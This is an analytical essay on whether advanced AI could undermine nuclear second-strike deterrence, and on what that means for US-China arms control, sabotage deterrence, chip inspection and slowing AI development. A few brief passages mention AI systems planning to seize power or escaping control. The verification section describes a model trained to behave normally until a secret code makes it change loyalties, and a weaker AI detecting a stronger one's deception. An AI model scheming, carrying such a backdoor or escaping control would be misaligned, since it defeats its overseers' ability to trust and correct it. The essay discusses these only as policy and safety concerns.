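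Cost is another obstacle. The Society estimates that a rival could add a missile for about $20 million, and that countering it from orbit would cost about 1,000 times as much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years for a system meant to stop only one or two North Korean missiles.

Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this cost advantage by automating engineering and administrative work. In one example, an interceptor's price falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall for the mid-2030s. The Society thinks cheaper launches could also cut costs by a factor of ten or more. If AI and cheaper launches each cut costs tenfold, the rival would still have a ten-to-one advantage on the Society's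 figures.

A rival could also attack the interceptors. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study by an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended orbital interceptors at about one-fortieth of the cost. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many interceptors at once. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences entirely.

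### Would a much larger industry remove these limits?

Many of the objections are about quantity. Winter-Levy said that making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of underwater drones. If each drone could detect a submarine within 2 kilometres, covering 26 million square kilometres would take at least 2 million drones, far more than any navy has today. But at the rate of industrial growth Shulman described to 80,000 Hours in 2024, with 12 doublings in a year, a fleet of 500 drones would grow to about 2 million. Seawater would still block radar, but this would matter less if a sensor were always close by.

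A state with a large industry could also combine several methods of attack. Suppose drones sabotage 94 per cent of the rival's 200 launchers, other weapons destroy 94 per cent of those left, and interceptors stop 94 per cent of any missiles fired. If each launcher carries one missile and all the failures are independent, there is about a 96 per cent chance that nothing gets through. A single method would have to be about 99.98 per cent effective to give the same chance. Shulman's critics have not directly answered this point, which is a strong one in favour of his 2024 argument.

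Submarines weaken the result because each one carries many missiles. An American submarine carries 20, and interceptors with a 94 per cent chance of stopping each missile would have only about a 29 per cent chance of stopping them all. The methods might also share a flaw, such as software that the same decoys can fool. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research institute, argues that some of these search problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy doubted that the case was that strong, but expected the need for testing and new military procedures to slow any government down.

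The equipment would also be hard to hide. Winter-Levy noted that other countries would see sensors spreading across the oceans or thousands of new interceptors in orbit, and would have time to react. They might see nothing if a state only improved the software that analyses its existing intelligence. Shulman's 2023 argument relies mainly on better software, so the strike it describes would be more of a surprise but would still face more of the physical limits. The build-up in his 2024 argument would overcome more of those limits, but the rival could watch it happen.

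### Could a rival's own AI restore the balance?

A rival does not need equally good AI to protect itself, because it has to save only a few weapons, and netting, decoys and faster trucks require little advanced technology. AI could also help it design better deceptions, as Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Press replies that machine learning is especially good at finding faint patterns in noise, so deception should become harder as the software and its training data improve. He adds that even sceptics accept that commanders will be less sure their forces can survive.

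How far the rival lags behind matters more than whether it has AI. If both countries' industries doubled every month, a six-month lead would give the attacker 64 times as much equipment. The rival could still keep up if each decoy cost the attacker more than 64 times as much to identify or destroy as it cost to build. With a one-year lead, the ratio would have to exceed 4,096, which few decoys are likely to achieve. If industry doubled only every six months, a one-year lead would give the attacker four times as much equipment, which ordinary countermeasures could probably offset.

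## What does the prospect mean for US–China competition and arms control?

A government could start reacting to the threat of a disarming first strike long before anyone could carry one out. Submarines and missiles stay in service for decades, so military planners have to guess what a rival's sensors will be able to find in the 2040s. If they expect their country to lose its second strike, the government could build more weapons, adopt launch on warning, or attack the rival's AI projects before those projects succeed. Any of these could make nuclear war more likely, even if the sceptics are right that a disarming first strike will remain impossible.

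### Is fear of AI behind China's build-up?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI could in theory track mobile missiles and submarines. Even if this proves very difficult, he said, the fear of it already drives countries such as China to expand their arsenals.

The timing suggests that AI is at most a secondary cause of China's nuclear build-up. Researchers found China's new silo fields in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), Hiim, Fravel and Trøan put more weight on Chinese worries about American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders also want a larger arsenal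 because they think it will make Washington treat China with more respect. If Zhao is right, reassurance about AI would slow the build-up only a little.

More launchers protect a state against some attacks. If China had three times as many mobile launchers, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one would leave about 20 on average instead of six or seven, and the chance of destroying them all would fall from 1 in 870 to about 1 in 660 million. But extra launchers add much less protection against a method that can find all of them, and China would then do better to add different kinds of weapons.

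Launch on warning protects even weapons that the attacker has found, but it makes false alarms far more dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Scharre doubts that AI would reliably make such a judgement, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on. In the same decade, the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack. Much of its data was worthless, because KGB officers had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had found anything.

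### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of attacks on AI projects to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. They might begin with cyber attacks that quietly spoil the training of a model, and attack data centres openly if that failed. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. To keep the arrangement stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres away from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance.

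The proposal depends on nuclear deterrence. If China bombed an American data centre, the threat of China's second strike would be the main thing discouraging the United States from an overwhelming response. If China thought the data centre was close to producing the means to disarm it, China would have to act before then, so it would be under pressure to attack early, when it knew least about what the project could do.

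Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as well as the threat of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, argue that states may be unable to tell how far a rival has got, and that sabotage might not delay it for long. AI progress is also gradual, which makes it harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. For example, METR recently took 11 weeks, with Anthropic's cooperation, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement without that access, and then decide whether it justified an act of war.

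### Why both sides might prefer a deal

Shulman puts more hope in negotiation. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that each bloc would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than it would like having its rivals at its mercy. As long as nobody knows who will win, both should be willing to give up a chance of dominance to avoid the risk of helplessness.

Suppose a bloc values dominance at *D* and helplessness at −*H*, compared with an agreement that keeps the balance of power. If it expects to win with probability *p*, it should prefer the agreement when

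*pD* < (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* < *H*/(*D* + *H*)

If helplessness is three times as bad as dominance is good, a bloc should take the deal unless it puts its chance of winning above 75 per cent. The risk that both sides lose control of their AI makes a deal even more attractive. But two overconfident governments could each put their chances at 80 per cent and both refuse. A government that pulls ahead will lose interest in a deal as its chances improve, which supports Shulman's advice to negotiate early.

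On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman said that only competition gave anyone a reason to rush through an intelligence explosion in a few months. He thought taking one to three years instead was clearly worthwhile if it would avert a 10 per cent chance of disaster. He was therefore enthusiastic about experiments that could catch AI systems planning to seize power. Strong evidence would make each government more cautious and give it reason to expect caution from the other.

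Shulman expected cooperation to become harder again as safety improved, because people tend to treat a risk of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent as zero. But the extra time would let each side watch the other keep its promises and respond in kind.

Evidence that AI might escape control would do little to calm fears of a disarming first strike, because a state with perfectly obedient AI would be better able to carry one out. So a deal would have to limit how governments use safe AI as well as how they develop AI.

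Shulman suggested that even people who favour rapid progress might accept a limit on growth under which the economy doubled every year instead of every month. A one-year lead would then give a country only twice as much equipment as its rival, instead of thousands of times as much. Such a limit would remove most of the danger he described in 2024, but it would not stop a state from using better software to search the data it already collects, as in his 2023 argument.

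A deal might also have to divide resources that nobody owns yet. Shulman suggested that states could receive quotas for the heat their industries release on Earth, based on population or past economic output, and shares of the resources in space. This would prevent one country from outgrowing all the others by claiming these resources first.

Allies would need assurances as well. Shulman noted that the major powers either built nuclear weapons or relied on an alliance with a country that had them. If Japan came to doubt that the American second-strike capability would survive, it would doubt the American promise to protect it, and might want nuclear weapons or a powerful AI programme of its own. An agreement between the United States and China would have to convince such countries that neither side would use a later lead in AI against them.

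### Could each side check that the other was complying?

Shulman has worked on this problem since at least 2009. At that time, opponents of AI regulation argued that competition between countries would defeat it, and some pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) discussed how AI differs from that case.

In an early version of the nuclear argument, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote that a country only months behind when an intelligence explosion began could end up many generations of technology behind, and that the leader might then be able to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. They concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an intelligence explosion would expose all of them to domination or accidental catastrophe.

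They also thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large, specialised equipment. AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout a country. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish.

Inspection looks more practical today because the most advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. His group's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a US–China deal to slow AI development for about a decade. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per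 cent to the cost of each new data centre.

Shulman wants governments to track chips in this way, but he warns that they would have to build the system years before they needed it, because treaties take a long time to negotiate and enforcement takes time to get right. If AI were doubling in capability every month, it would be too late to start.

Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. Such a project might still reach a dangerous level eventually. Shulman noted in 2024 that better software had let some AI systems match earlier results with a hundredth of the computation. After another hundredfold improvement, the undeclared 1 per cent of computing power could do as much as the whole declared stock could when the deal began. *Plan A* would also require companies to publish their AI research, which would make it easier for a secret project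 to copy such improvements. Inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters of chips each year.

Counting chips also wouldn't reveal whether a military was using some of them to look for submarines. A state might not need many new chips for this if better software let it do more with the ones it had.

AI could help the two sides draft and check an agreement, but neither could safely trust a system that the other had built. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that Russian or Chinese experts cannot find every weakness in a product as large as Windows, and that there is some evidence of the same problem with AI. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it received a secret code and then change its loyalties. Sharing the source code would help but would not be enough, since programmers have hidden vulnerabilities in code that anyone could read. The country in the lead might refuse to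 share its best model anyway, because much of its bargaining power would come from that model.

Shulman's partial solution is for the weaker side to use its own AI to question the stronger side's AI. Checking an argument is often easier than making one, so a weaker model might detect a stronger one's deception, especially if the stronger one had to announce its experiments in advance and carry them out on camera. This could work well for a claim such as "this training method is safe", but it would work badly for "we cannot find your submarines", because the stronger side could support that claim only by revealing what its sensors can do.

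### When is slowing down most useful?

Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He thought a pause would be far more useful once AI could automate AI research, when six months instead of two might decide whether safety work was finished in time. Governments would also be more willing to act by then, because the evidence of danger would be clearer. A voluntary pause in 2023 would have shifted influence to the least worried companies, and a pause by one country would have shifted it to rivals that continued. He was more supportive of a binding agreement among all the great powers. By his reasoning, the case for slowing down is stronger now than when he gave the interview, since AI is already speeding up AI research.

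Shulman ranked three outcomes. The best would be an international deal to control the pace of AI around the time AI automates its own development. The next best would be a race between large blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. The worst would be a very close race between companies.

A mathematical model he helped write gives some support to this ranking. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

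A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures hostility, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The winner therefore takes every precaution if it leads by *e* or more, and almost none if it has almost no lead. For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following risks.

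| Hostility (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own. If teams do know their own progress and hostility is at its maximum, learning about a rival's progress never reduces the risk, and increases it if skill is important enough. When hostility and the importance of skill are both lower, learning about a rival's progress can reduce the risk, because a team that would otherwise cut corners may discover that it is comfortably ahead.

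This is a reason for inspectors to check limits on chips without revealing how close each side is to a breakthrough, at least while relations are bad. But Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. The main results also assume that the teams cannot make agreements, and the model leaves out attacks by one team on another.

That omission matters for Shulman's second-best outcome. A one-year lead would give the United States time to work on safety and reduce the risk of an accident, but on his 2024 argument it could also be enough to leave China defenceless. Chinese leaders who believed this would have a strong reason to sabotage American AI, or launch a preventive attack, while they still could. The United States would probably have to accept some of the limits and inspections in Shulman's first choice to keep such a race peaceful.

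### Arms control in 2026

Recent events are discouraging for arms control. New START had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin offered in 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, but when the treaty expired in February 2026, Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension. China was never a party, and says the United States and Russia must shrink their larger arsenals first. If governments struggle to maintain inspections of missiles, which are easy to count, they will find it harder to agree on inspections of AI.

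The United States and China agreed on one relevant principle in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre wants the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council to join them, and wants a clearer definition of control. The statement might reduce the danger of an automated launch, but it does not restrict the use of AI to find another country's weapons. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of a broader agreement on AI.

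In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the contributors share doubts about how well traditional arms control suits AGI, though they consider different views of whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance. One difficulty is that a warhead has a single purpose, while the same chips can help design medicines or search for submarines. Shulman and Armstrong had already warned that the economic benefits of AI would make restrictions unpopular.

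Kokotajlo proposes continuous cooperation instead of reliance on a single treaty. He compares *Plan A* to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials of two mutually suspicious governments were in constant contact. The comparison is imperfect, because those governments were fighting a common enemy that had already attacked the Soviet Union. *Plan A* puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

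Support for slowing down has grown inside the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. This is similar to Shulman's advice to prepare the means of slowing down before they are needed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed US legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. One such wait would be far shorter than the year or more Shulman had in mind, but several in a row could add up to a similar delay.

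Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, even though an American law would not bind China. He thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow China too. If he is wrong about that, the American lead would shrink, and the two countries would move towards the close race that Shulman most wants to avoid.
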